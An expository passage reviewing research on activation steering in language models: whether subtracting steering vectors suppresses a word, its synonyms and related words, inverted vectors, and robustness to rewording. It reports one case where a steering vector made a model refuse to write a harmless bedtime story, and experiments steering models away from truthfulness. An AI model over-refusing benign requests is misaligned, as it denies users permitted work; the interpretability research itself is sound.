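ℓ′(w) = ℓ(w) − s·max(0, u_w·e)

This formula lowers the logits of words that align with the concept and leaves the rest unchanged. It applies a separate test to each word in the vocabulary, whereas the gated formula for activations in the first section applies one test to the whole activation.

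The correction stops a word's logit from rising, but the word can still become more likely when other words lose probability. *Problem* keeps its logit, for example, but can gain some of the probability that the publishing words lose. Steerling also subtracts from the residual stream, and that subtraction has no such gate, so it may still promote some words that point in the opposite direction.

Steerling's developers also found that the same steering strength shifts the logits much more for some concepts than for others. To make strengths comparable, they divide a fixed target by the largest increase that the concept's direction can cause in any word's logit. This sets the largest direct increase when they add a concept. When they subtract it, the calculation sets the largest decrease at each injection but doesn't limit the largest increase, which depends on the word whose logit would fall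 most if they added the concept.

### When the edit is at an earlier layer

Most steering takes place in the middle layers, where the dot product of v with a word's row is no longer enough to predict the word's logit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits of a real model, after subtraction at some earlier layer, as:

logits = W · norm(h − αv + R(α))

W is the unembedding, and norm is the final rescaling. The residual stream carries −αv straight to the output, producing the direct effect derived above. R(α) is everything the later layers add, and it changes with the edit because those layers compute it from the edited vector. For instance, a later layer might respond to a happy context by raising the logits of *happy*, *glad* and *cheerful* together. If the edit removes what that layer responds to, all three words lose the boost, even if their rows of W are perpendicular to v. Later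 layers could also partly restore what the edit removed.

The part of a steering vector that acts directly on the output can be a small fraction of the whole. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered models from one software tool to another, which they choose by writing its name. The average cosine between the steering vector and the difference between the two names' unembedding rows was 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.24 in Qwen 3 4B. Random directions gave only 0.011 to 0.015, so the alignment is not due to chance. But a cosine of 0.19 means that less than 4% of the vector's squared length lies along that difference. Apart from the effects of rescaling, the rest can influence the choice between the two names only through later layers.

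*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tests whether a vector that makes a model reconsider its reasoning works simply by raising the logits of words such as *wait*. The researchers projected the vector, taken from layer 10, onto the unembedding rows of those words and concluded that it represents something more abstract. If they are right, subtracting the vector should reduce other ways of backtracking as well as the word *wait*.

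The last layer may be a special case. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve a model's reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors at most earlier layers pushed the final activation in a similar direction, but the last-layer vector pushed it in a different one. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector was closest to the rows of particular tokens, including *To* and *So*. This suggests that a last-layer edit acts more on individual words, while an earlier edit relies on computation that the later layers already perform.

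The effects level off because the final rescaling keeps the final vector at a roughly constant size. At very high strengths, −αv outweighs everything else in that vector, and the logits settle at fixed values that depend only on v. The model then gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt, so steering at these strengths can't be used to study how suppression varies with wording or context.

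Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. When they added the vector for joy at high strength, the most likely next tokens included *happiness*, *joyful*, *ecstatic* and *laughter*. Adding one vector made several related words more likely, so it is plausible that subtracting it would make them all less likely. When they steered at early layers, the words that became most likely were less related to the concept.

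They also ran the edit in reverse, steering away from six concepts at a middle layer. They tracked the eight tokens most likely to come next at a strength of −200. Most of these rose in probability and then fell, as the theory predicts, and none was related to the suppressed concept. But the plots cover only these tokens, which took the place of the suppressed words, so the experiment can't show whether synonyms became less likely along with the target or briefly replaced it.

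One result confirms that the simple sum works only at the end of the network. At the final layer, the tokens that dominated under strong steering were those with the most extreme values of M, but at intermediate layers they generally weren't.

The share of whole responses that expressed the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shape, though less cleanly for some concepts, such as lying. Sometimes it rose, dipped and rose again as the steering strength increased. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced one such case, for the concept of evil in Gemma 3 1B, to the LLM judge. At low strengths the model wrote loosely related words such as *cold* and *sad*, and the judge wrongly counted them as evil. Giving the judge examples of near misses removed most of this early spike. Other irregularities arose because, at some strengths, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, so the output broke down.

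### Directions that work in reverse

All of this assumes that subtracting a vector reduces the concept it represents. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found some vectors that increase the concept when subtracted. They steered attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current position. For each head, they built a difference-of-means vector and measured how well it detected a concept using the AUC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a text without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

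Torop and colleagues tested three models on five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. They steered each head with a high AUC separately, at more than 40 strengths, and measured the effect on multiple-choice answers. In each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they found heads whose vectors reliably had the opposite of the intended effect. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, but adding it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking and subtracting it made them more so, with a perfect negative rank correlation between strength and score.

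To find out what distinguishes inverted vectors from ordinary ones, Torop and colleagues looked at later heads that also detect the concept. These heads responded as if the concept were present when an ordinary vector was added, and as if it were absent when an inverted one was added. This happened before the model had written anything, so it can't be a side effect of the generated text. They turned the response into a score and tested it on 45 inverted and 45 ordinary vectors. The sign of the score identified the type correctly 81% of the time. They present the score as a diagnostic rather than a cause, and it doesn't explain why some heads work backwards.

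They then used it to correct Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers many heads at once and selects them by how well they detect the concept. Reversing the heads with negative scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments on open-ended answers. For example, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.71 on the truthfulness test without steering. The standard method, set to suppress truthfulness, raised the score to 0.75, but reversing some of the heads lowered it to 0.65.

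These results show that inverted vectors exist, but not how common they are, because Torop and colleagues selected the three clearest examples for each combination of model and concept. They also steered individual heads rather than the whole residual stream, and the concepts were broad behaviours rather than words.

Vectors in the residual stream that detect a concept well usually also steer it well. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared detection and steering across six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. For each vector, they divided the squared distance between the average activations with and without the concept by the spread within each group. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering. Inverted heads are compatible with this result, since the residual stream combines the output of many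 heads and a few that work backwards may have little influence on the total. But a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, so a vector that detects a concept well still needs a direct test before it is used for suppression. Even with single words, some vectors built to exclude a word make the model use it more.

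## Does suppressing one word also suppress its synonyms and related words?

Steering can make a model use a particular word less often, but it is much less certain that the word's synonyms also become rarer, because the most direct experiments on single words either count only that word or score how well the model switches to a different one. Their results suggest that the effect depends on which words are contrasted to build the steering vector. A vector built by contrasting a word with one closely related word can make the model use another related word instead. An average of several such vectors also has some effect on related words that weren't used to build it.

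### Suppressing the word itself

An obvious way to build a vector against a word is to derive it from an instruction not to use that word. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) first tried this in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*. They added an instruction to leave out a given word to ordinary requests, then averaged the resulting change in the activation at the last token of the prompt. Adding this vector should have had the same effect as the instruction.

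When Stolfo and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the unembedding, however, the highest-scoring tokens were often forms of the forbidden word. In Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, the vector against *books* favoured *books*, *Books* and *book*. They concluded that adding such a vector makes the model more likely to write the word. This evidence covers only the vector's direct effect on the logits. A few words also didn't fit the pattern. The vector against *adult* favoured *youth* and *children*, and the one against *hypothesis* favoured *instead*.

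This probably happens because the instruction has to name the word. If only one set of prompts mentions *books*, the difference between the two sets includes both the mention of books and the instruction to avoid them. In Turner and colleagues' original pair of wedding prompts, both prompts mention weddings, so the mention largely cancels out.

Stolfo and colleagues solved the problem by building vectors from instructions to *include* a word and subtracting them, so that both the mention of the word and the request for it steer the model away from it. They used only 20 requests per word, often on subjects unrelated to it. In validation tests, subtracting these vectors consistently kept the word out more often than adding vectors built from instructions to exclude it, and produced less repetitive text at the same success rate.

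For the main test they used 117 prompts from IFEval, a set of requests with instructions that a program can check. Each prompt forbade one word, and they ran it with and without that instruction on Phi-3 Mini and Google's Gemma 2 2B. They plot the success rates without giving exact values, but report which changes were significant at the 1% level. Steering significantly reduced use of the word in both models when the instruction was removed, but the reduction was significant only in Gemma when the instruction was included.

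In one of their examples, the prompt asked for the steps to document something in SAP, a business software system, and told the model not to use the word *step*. Without steering, the model still wrote "By following these steps." With steering, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide." The steered response is still a set of instructions, with *guide* in place of *steps*. The program checks only for the forbidden word, so it records a success, just as it would if the model had dropped the idea altogether.

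The quality scores are also inconclusive. GPT-4o wrote up to five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then used them to mark the responses. Steering against a word barely changed the average score. That could be because the model kept the content and changed the wording, or because many of the forbidden words were easy to leave out. Stronger subtraction kept the word out of more responses but gradually lowered response quality.

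The exclusion vectors give some reason to expect suppression to spread to related words. The vector against *fish* favoured *marine* as well as *fish* itself. The vector against *congress* favoured *parlament* and *Legisl*, the beginning of *legislature*, and the one against *water vapor* favoured the Spanish word *agua*. If the inclusion vectors point towards the same related words, subtracting them would directly lower those words' logits. The related words could still become more common by taking over some of the probability that the forbidden word loses.

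The choice of layer may limit how far the suppression spreads. The team subtracted the vectors at layer 28 of 32 in Phi-3 Mini and layer 22 of 26 in Gemma, which leaves few later layers to spread the change to other expressions of the concept. Subtracting them in the middle of the network might affect more of those expressions.

### Steering from one word to another

Wang and colleagues tested related words, but their aim was to replace words rather than just suppress them. Each of their vectors is meant to make the model avoid a source word and use a chosen replacement instead. They picked 15 replacements, from concrete nouns such as *bank* and *clinic* to abstract ones such as *guilt* and *luck*, and gave each one five source words. For *bank*, these were *treasury*, *lender*, *brokerage*, *exchange* and *fund*. They also chose another three to five related words per replacement, which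 they used only to test the vectors, not to build them.

The vectors come from the Hangman clues described earlier. For each pair of words, GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists, of which about 130 passed four filters. The first filter removed any list that contained either word or a variant of it, so these vectors can't pick up a mere mention of the word, as happened with the exclusion instructions. Another filter removed clues when a simple classifier couldn't identify from the model's activations which word they pointed to. Leaving out this filter hurt results most, lowering the average score on sentences that evoke the replacement from 1.28 to 0.84 out of 2.

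The test sentences break off just before the important word. For *bank*, they included:

- **Evokes the replacement:** "She needed a place to deposit her paycheck and update her balance at the"
- **Evokes a source word:** "The government moved public reserves to the"
- **Evokes an unrelated word:** "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local"

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B completed the second sentence with *treasury* when unsteered and *bank* when steered. GPT-4o compared the steered and unsteered completions and scored the shift towards the replacement as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear). When scores of 1 and 2 both counted as success, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 87% of 200 completions.

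The team built a vector from each of five source words, then averaged the five vectors. They applied both the single-word and averaged vectors at layer 11 of Llama. The table gives the average scores and those of a simpler baseline.

| Word the sentence evokes | One source word | Average of five | Baseline, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1.28 | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| Source word | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
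| Held-out related word | – | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The first row is the least useful for judging suppression, because its sentences already lead the unsteered model to the replacement. The important comparison is between the held-out words and the unrelated ones. With the averaged vector, held-out words scored 0.36 points higher than unrelated words, and source words scored 0.56 points higher. The held-out words, which the vector was not built to avoid, therefore showed nearly two thirds of the source words' advantage.

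For example, *remorse* was a held-out word for *guilt*. Llama completed "When the evidence was laid out, he lowered his eyes and a sense of" with *remorse*, and the averaged vector changed this to *guilt*. *Remorse* was not entirely new to the vector, since it appears in the clues for both *guilt* and *shame*, but it is on both sides of that contrast, so its contribution should mostly cancel out.

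The averages don't show how many completions changed. A score of 0.79 could mean that 79% of completions shifted partially, or that about 40% shifted clearly and the rest not at all. For held-out words, the share that shifted at least partially is between 30% and 59%. Scores also varied by word. On sentences that evoke a source word, the averaged vector scored 1.08 for *negligence* and 0.56 for *ambiguity*.

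In the Llama results, the held-out score is 75% of the source-word score, to within rounding, for all 15 replacements. This is odd, because two separate sets of sentences would normally give a ratio that varies from word to word. In the team's second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, it ranges from 67% to 86%. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the Qwen results are safer evidence that the effect carries over to held-out words. Qwen's averages are similar to Llama's, at 0.72 for source words, 0.56 for held-out words and 0.21 for unrelated ones.

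### Why one source word is not enough

Wang and colleagues found that a vector built from *treasury* alone reliably turned *treasury* into *bank* in Llama's output. But on sentences where Llama would have written *lender* or *branch*, the steered model switched to some other related word. They don't report how often this happened, but it is the behaviour that matters most to anyone trying to suppress a concept.

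An invented example shows how the drift can arise. Each word is a vector of three numbers, for public finance, lending and everyday accounts. *Treasury* is (1, 0, 0), *lender* is (0, 1, 0), *bank* is (0, 0, 1) and *credit union* is (0, 0.6, 0.6). The model writes the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the model's activation.

The vector from *treasury* to *bank* is (0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 1). The vector from *lender* to *bank* is (0, −1, 1), and the average of the two is (−0.5, −0.5, 1). Now take a sentence that evokes *lender*, with an activation of (0, 1, 0):

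| Word | No steering | *Treasury* vector added | Averaged vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lender* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *bank* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *credit union* | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| *treasury* | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The *treasury* vector raises everyday accounts without lowering lending, so *credit union*, which has some of both, ranks first. The averaged vector also lowers lending, so *bank* ranks first instead. On a sentence that evokes *treasury*, both vectors would lead to *bank*.

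The contrast determines which related words are suppressed. The *treasury* vector doesn't change the score of *lender*, although the two words are related. It can still displace *lender* by raising the score of another word for a financial institution. A test that counted only *lender* would then show suppression, even though the total count of words for financial institutions had not changed.

### What the vectors have in common

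Averaging also strengthens whatever the separate vectors share. Wang and colleagues measured the cosines between the five vectors for *bank*, *clinic* and *guilt*, and found that they were mostly around 0.3 to 0.4. Suppose k vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of ρ. The cosine between their average and any one of them is:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If five vectors have a cosine of 0.35 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.69 with their average. A sixth vector that also has a cosine of 0.35 with each of the five has a cosine of 0.51 with the average. If the vector for a held-out word is like this sixth vector, the average is closer to it than any of the five is, but closer still to the five themselves. This matches the order of the scores.

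Wang and colleagues suggest that related words share a "local subspace," meaning that the model represents them along partly the same directions. The cosines are weak evidence for this, because all five vectors end at the same replacement word, which is enough to produce a positive cosine, even a larger one than the team found. For example, if *bank*, *treasury* and *lender* were three points equally far apart, the lines from *treasury* and *lender* would meet at *bank* at an angle of 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. Unrelated words such as *bank*, *trumpet* and *invoice* would give the same cosine if they were equally far apart. The measured values could be lower because of sampling noise in the clues, or because the source words lie further from one another than from *bank*.

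The held-out scores are better evidence because they come from the model's output and can be compared with scores for unrelated words, but they too have another possible explanation. *Bank* is already a plausible ending for a sentence that evokes *vault*, and an implausible one for a sentence about a vaccine appointment. Suppose the vector only raises the logit of *bank* by 3 in every sentence. If *bank* starts at a probability of 10%, it rises to about 69%, but if it starts at 0.1%, it reaches only 2%. Held-out words would then score higher than unrelated ones even if the vector had no direct effect on *vault*. Comparing the logits of *vault* before and after steering would show whether the vector also suppresses *vault*.

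The baseline tests whether the words' identities alone are enough. It uses input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The team subtracted the source words' average embedding from the replacement's and scaled the result to the length of the Hangman vector. The resulting vector worked much worse than the Hangman vector, scoring lower on held-out related words (0.16) than on unrelated ones (0.26). It also raised the perplexity of the completions by 1.57 to 2.35, compared with 0.11 to 0.29 for the Hangman vector.

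For the sentence about public reserves, a baseline vector led Llama to write "bank of the river, away from the rising flood," which uses the right word in the wrong sense. Unlike the Hangman clues, which specify a meaning, the embedding of *bank* has to represent both the river and the money senses.

The baseline doesn't represent all token-level vectors. Input embeddings are used at the start of the network, but the team added their difference at layer 11, where the model may use different directions. They looked for a better layer and strength for the baseline but didn't find any. They didn't test a vector made from the unembedding rows, which would be a stronger baseline because those rows determine the logits directly.

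### What the scores leave open about synonyms

The judge scored whether the replacement appeared, not whether the old word disappeared, so the held-out result doesn't establish that suppressing *lender* also suppresses related words. If steering changed *lender* to *credit union*, the old word would be gone but the completion would probably score 0. Conversely, the judge could call a completion a partial shift even though the source word is still there. For example, in one of the baseline's outputs, where the source word is *shame*, a woman feels "guilt, yet the shame still lingered in her chest."

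Wang and colleagues' experiment also depends on substitution, since the vector always pushes the model towards a closely related word. Replacing *remorse* with *guilt* is the result they wanted, but it would be a failure for someone trying to keep the whole emotion out of the text. The experiment therefore can't show what the model would do if it had to avoid every related word too.

The team also tried to exclude strict synonyms. GPT-4o rated each candidate source word from 1 to 5 on whether it belonged to the same area of meaning as the replacement, whether it was a distinct word rather than a synonym, and whether a Hangman player might confuse the two. Many near-synonyms still got through, including *treachery* for *betrayal*, *culpability* for *guilt*, *apparatus* for *machine* and *mistake* for *fault*. One reason may be that the team averaged the three ratings, so high ratings on the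 other two criteria could offset a low rating on distinctness.

A second check used WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets in a network. The similarity of two words is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of links between their sets, and the team rejected any pair above 0.7. Words in the same set score 1 and words one link apart score 0.5, so the rule can exclude only words that share a set. The paper gives *belief* and *trust* as an example of a pair that is too close, with a similarity of 0.86, but the formula can't produce that value for any whole number of links. *Trust* also appears among the held-out words for *belief*, despite that score.

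The scores therefore average over both near-synonyms, such as *treachery* and *betrayal*, and words that are only related, such as *treasury* and *bank*. If suppression follows meaning, it should affect near-synonyms more strongly than related words, but testing this would require separate results for the two groups.

Stolfo and colleagues suppress words but don't count their synonyms. Wang and colleagues do test related words, but not how often they disappear. A study could combine the two designs by subtracting an inclusion vector for *wedding*, for example, and counting *marriage ceremony* and *nuptials* in the same responses. Averaging the inclusion vectors for all three expressions before subtracting might suppress the concept more evenly. Wang and colleagues' results make this worth trying but don't show that it would work, because the vectors they average all push towards the same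 replacement.

### Narrow and broad concepts

In an early experiment, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tested whether a broad target is harder to suppress cleanly than a narrow one. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, they steered Llama 2 7B Chat away from either programming in general or Python specifically. They averaged the model's activations over 5,000 samples each of ordinary text, mixed code and Python. To suppress a skill, they subtracted its average and added the average for ordinary text.

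The researchers measured how often the model's most likely next token was correct on 500,000 tokens of ordinary text and 500,000 tokens of code. At the middle layers, steering that reduced accuracy on code by 10% reduced it on text by only about 3%. Stronger steering at layer 15 reduced accuracy by 40% on code and 20% on text. They had expected Python, a narrower skill than coding in general, to be easier to isolate, but steering against it had much the same side effects on ordinary text.

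This result could mean that a broad concept is no harder to steer than a narrow one, or that the two vectors were nearly the same. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that Python may have made up much of the code in Llama 2's training data, and they suggest removing other languages as a further test. They measured damage only to ordinary text, which is much less closely related to Python than JavaScript is. They didn't check whether the Python vector also damaged the model's JavaScript, which would be like checking whether suppressing *wedding* also suppresses *marriage*.

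They also tried to combine steering vectors, with less success than Wang and colleagues. They merged the vectors for five behaviours, including short-sightedness and wealth-seeking, in eight ways, and only short-sightedness kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. One possible reason is that averaging dilutes each vector. By the formula for averages, the average of five perpendicular vectors, which have a ρ of 0, contains only a fifth of each. With a ρ of 0.35, it contains nearly half of each, because the vectors overlap. Dilution is at most part of the explanation, since some of the eight combinations were sums rather than averages, and most of these failed too. Adding each vector at a different layer worked better.

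This suggests that averaging is more likely to suppress a concept when the words share a meaning than when they come from an arbitrary list of banned words. A combined vector for *wedding*, *nuptials* and *marriage ceremony* would reinforce what they have in common, while a combined vector for *wedding*, *invoice* and *tent* might weaken the effect on all three.

### When is reaching a neighbour damage?

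Most people would probably agree that a vector against *wedding* should not alter a recipe or a proof. Whether it should also suppress synonyms and related words depends on why someone wants to suppress the word.

| Purpose | Synonyms | Related words | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop overusing a word | May take its place | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |
| Replace one term with another | Only the chosen term should increase | Should stay the same | Should stay the same |
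| Keep a subject out | Should decrease | Should decrease where they imply the subject | Should stay the same |

Whether synonyms should be suppressed too depends on the purpose of the steering. An editor who is tired of reading *crucial* would be happy with *important*, but a school that doesn't want its chatbot to explain how to make explosives would also want synonyms for *explosives* suppressed. The school also has to decide how far the restriction should extend, since a vector that also suppresses *fertiliser* and *mining* may interfere with geography and chemistry lessons.

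Wang and colleagues' examples show that a fluent substitution can still change the facts. In one, an ambulance takes a man to the nearest *hospital* after a crash, and steering Llama changes the word to *clinic*. In another, travellers rush into a station to find their platform. After steering, they rush into an airport to catch their flight. Both steered completions make sense and move towards the chosen replacement, so they count as successes. But if someone only wanted to avoid the word *station*, changing the train journey to a flight would damage the text.

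On unrelated sentences, the vectors usually did little harm. The averaged Hangman vector raised perplexity by only 0.11, and the sample completions changed in small ways, such as from *half empty* to *mostly empty*. But the average score of 0.23 on these sentences means the judge marked at least a partial shift in 12% to 23% of them. Some of these may be scoring errors, but it is hard to tell how many because Wang and colleagues don't report how the judge scores two unsteered completions of the same sentence.

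They do include an unsteered baseline in a smaller experiment on behaviours, which they call preliminary. To make Llama refuse harmful requests, they contrasted clues such as *sorry*, *cannot* and *decline* with clues such as *sure*, *yes* and *help*. The resulting vector raised the refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66 on harmful requests and from 0.08 to 0.28 on harmless ones. A vector from Contrastive Activation Addition, an established method that uses pairs of multiple-choice answers, reached 1.36 on harmful requests but 0.58 on harmless ones. In one case, this second vector made the model refuse to write a bedtime story about a friendly dragon.

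The most revealing tests of whether suppression is selective use sentences closely related to the suppressed word. A vector against *wedding* will probably not affect a proof about eigenvalues. It is more likely to affect a sentence about a christening, an anniversary or a bride's career as an engineer, and a tester has to decide in advance which of those should change.

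## Does the effect hold when the prompt is reworded, reformatted or translated?

When a prompt is reworded, reformatted or translated, steering usually keeps much of its average effect, but its effect on a single prompt can shrink, vanish or reverse. The experiments on single words don't test this because they keep the prompt the same. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who steered a model towards a behaviour or a task, and none of them counted how often a suppressed word came back when they reworded the prompt.

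### Testing one vector under two wordings

Rewording a prompt can change how often *wedding* appears even without steering, so testing a *wedding* vector on a new wording requires an unsteered run for each wording. Suppose steering lowers the rate from 80% to 20% under the original wording and from 50% to 20% under the new one. The steered rates match, but the reduction has dropped from 60 percentage points to 30.

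A smaller effect under the new wording could mean that the vector doesn't transfer, or that no vector works well on those prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a ratio to tell these apart:

relative steerability = (effect of v_A on prompts B) / (effect of v_B on prompts B)

Here v_A is the vector built on the original prompts and v_B is the vector built on the new prompts, B. If v_A lowers the rate by 30 points and v_B lowers it by 40, the ratio of v_A's effect to v_B's is 0.75.

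Their early, broad study used 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's opinions and behaviour. Each question had two answers, one of which matched the behaviour being tested. They measured how quickly the logit of the matching answer rose relative to the other as the steering strength went from −1.5 to 1.5. To change the prompts, they added an instruction for or against the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

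In both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompts tended to stay easy under new prompts that included an instruction for or against the behaviour. This is a harder test than a paraphrase because the instruction changes the request. The average effect was smaller under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors also transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. A vector built on neutral requests may therefore transfer less well to the prompts where it is most needed, those that would lead the unsteered model to dwell on the unwanted subject.

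Even the order of the answers affected steering. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer matching the behaviour was (A) as often as (B), but steering worked better for some behaviours when that answer was (A) and for others when it was (B). For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions, and the position of the matching answer explained part of the variation between questions.

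### Paraphrased instructions

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, changed only the wording of the instructions. They wanted models to judge arguments by their logic rather than their believability. For instance, if all students read and some readers are professors, a model may accept that some students must be professors, which is believable but doesn't follow.

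The steering vector was the difference of means between arguments that the model judged correctly and those it misjudged. The "content effect" is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between believable and unbelievable arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut the content effect from 44 points to 6.

Those figures are for the original instructions. To test robustness, Valentino and colleagues built the vector with the original instructions and tested it with randomly chosen new versions. GPT-4.5 wrote these, some by paraphrasing and some by working out the instructions from five solved examples. Steering remained effective overall in all three models for which they plot results, but the results were noisier and the best steering strength changed. A strength tuned on one wording may therefore be too weak or too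 strong for another.

The arguments themselves stayed the same. The equivalent for weddings would be to change "Describe a wedding" to "Write a description of a wedding," a much smaller change than asking about the day two people get married. The study's multilingual test measures whether steering makes the model worse at predicting English, Chinese and German text, not whether the vector reduces the bias in arguments written in Chinese or German.

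Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, reworded the description of a program in prompts that always ended with the same passage. After the model read the prompt, they blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the shared ending. They then edited the stored keys and values, which are numbers that a model keeps for each token and uses to write later ones.

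To turn a request for the sum of a number's digits into one for their product, researchers take the difference between the model's stored states for the two programs and add it to the state they want to change. They can calculate this difference entirely from other programming languages, so an edit for a Haskell program can come from Java, Rust and seven others. The new program has to pass six tests. In four recent models, edits from other languages generally had most of the effect of edits from the same language, although each such comparison rests on only 36 trials per model.

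In their main experiments, Christensen and colleagues described each program in the same words in the prompts used to build the edit and the prompt being edited. They also tried four variations with paraphrased descriptions, three of which tested a phrasing not used to build the edit. The edits still mostly worked, but less often than with fixed wording. The drop was most noticeable for edits built only from the language being tested, and averaging over several phrasings seemed to reduce it. The researchers suggest that averaging cancels out what is specific to each phrasing. If the same is true of suppression, a *wedding* vector built from many differently worded requests should be less affected by rewording than one built from a single template.

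A further experiment changed the wording, the programming language and the underlying function at once, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. Christensen and colleagues tested edits such as "square the result" 160 times on each model. The edits worked in 111 trials for RWKV-7 13B, 88 for Qwen 3.6 27B, 71 for Gemma 4 26B and 48 for Gemma 4 31B. In RWKV-7, 48 of the 49 failed programs still visibly contained the modification but put it in the wrong place or otherwise got the calculation wrong, so a pass-or-fail test understates how often the edit had some effect.

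### Seven ways to build the same vector

Prompt wording can also affect the vector itself. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. The types combine up to three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. The researchers built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

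Vectors from all seven prompt types moved the model towards the behaviour on average, and no type was clearly best. But the vectors often pointed in very different directions. For the same behaviour, the cosine between vectors from two different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. It was highest, at 0.61 to 0.86, among types that filled in the answer and also gave an instruction, examples or both. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because vectors built from different samples of 200 or more questions of the same type had cosines above 0.99.

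Vectors can differ this much and still have the same effect if they share a small component that affects the behaviour. For example, the vectors (1, 3.6, 0) and (1, 0, 3.6) have a cosine of 0.07, but adding either one to a model's activations raises the first number by 1. If only that number affects the behaviour, both vectors change it equally. The other two numbers might represent features of the prompts, such as the presence of an instruction.

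*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun, extends the analysis of these experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. It concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents a behaviour, not on how the prompts are worded. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of vector were usually hard to steer with the others. For these behaviours, the vector's direction also varied most between individual pairs of activations.

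This conclusion applies only to the prompts used to build the vectors. The test questions always had the same format, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a user rewords a request. The thesis acknowledges that this format may also have favoured vectors built from prompts of the same type.

### How a stable average hides failures

For each of the seven prompt types, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. The share varied from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Even for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, it was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the prompt type. These figures include shifts of any size, and many would not have changed the model's answer.

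The average effect of steering can be statistically significant even when many of the individual effects are negative. Suppose the effects follow a bell curve and a third of them are negative. Their standard deviation is then about 2.3 times their average. With 500 questions, the average would still be nearly ten standard errors above zero, which is far beyond the usual threshold for significance.

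The average can also stay the same while the failures move from one prompt to another. In this invented example, an unsteered model writes *wedding* in 70% of its responses to each of four requests. The table gives the rates after steering.

| Request | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a summer party | 10% | 60% |
| Describe a village church | 10% | 80% |
| Describe a family album | 60% | 10% |
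| Describe a hotel's busiest day | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

The average falls from 70% to 40% under both wordings, but this overstates how well the vector transfers, because it doesn't work well under both wordings for any of the four requests. Each request's worst result across wordings, here 60% or 80%, is more useful to someone who needs to keep a word out however users phrase their requests.

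Braun's thesis reports a milder version of this pattern. The average effects on each behaviour correlate strongly across vectors built from different types of prompt, often above 0.8, but the correlations for individual questions are much more mixed. Vectors built only from five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others, so they tended to work best on the questions where those others worked worst. Braun varies the vector and keeps the question fixed, the reverse of the wedding example, but in both cases averaging over prompts hides where the failures are.

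### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports the most detailed test of format and language. The researchers looked for vectors that represent a task the same way however the prompt presents it. They used seven tasks, including giving a word's opposite, synonym or plural. Each task appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple choice in English. The open-ended prompts gave five worked examples, such as *hot* → *cold*, followed by a new word, and the multiple-choice prompts gave three examples. The researchers ran 50 prompts for each combination of task and format, 1,050 in all, on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models.

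They built two kinds of vector, each the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads. A function vector uses the heads that contribute most to the right answer. To find these heads, they scrambled the examples (*house* → *cold*, *eagle* → *small*) so they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unscrambled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

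A concept vector uses the heads whose output depends most on the task and least on the format. To find them, the team calculated the cosine between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then ranked the heads by how closely these cosines matched a table with 1 for pairs that share a task and 0 for pairs that don't. A head ranks high if its outputs for prompts that ask for opposites are similar in English, French and multiple choice but differ from its outputs for prompts that ask for plurals.

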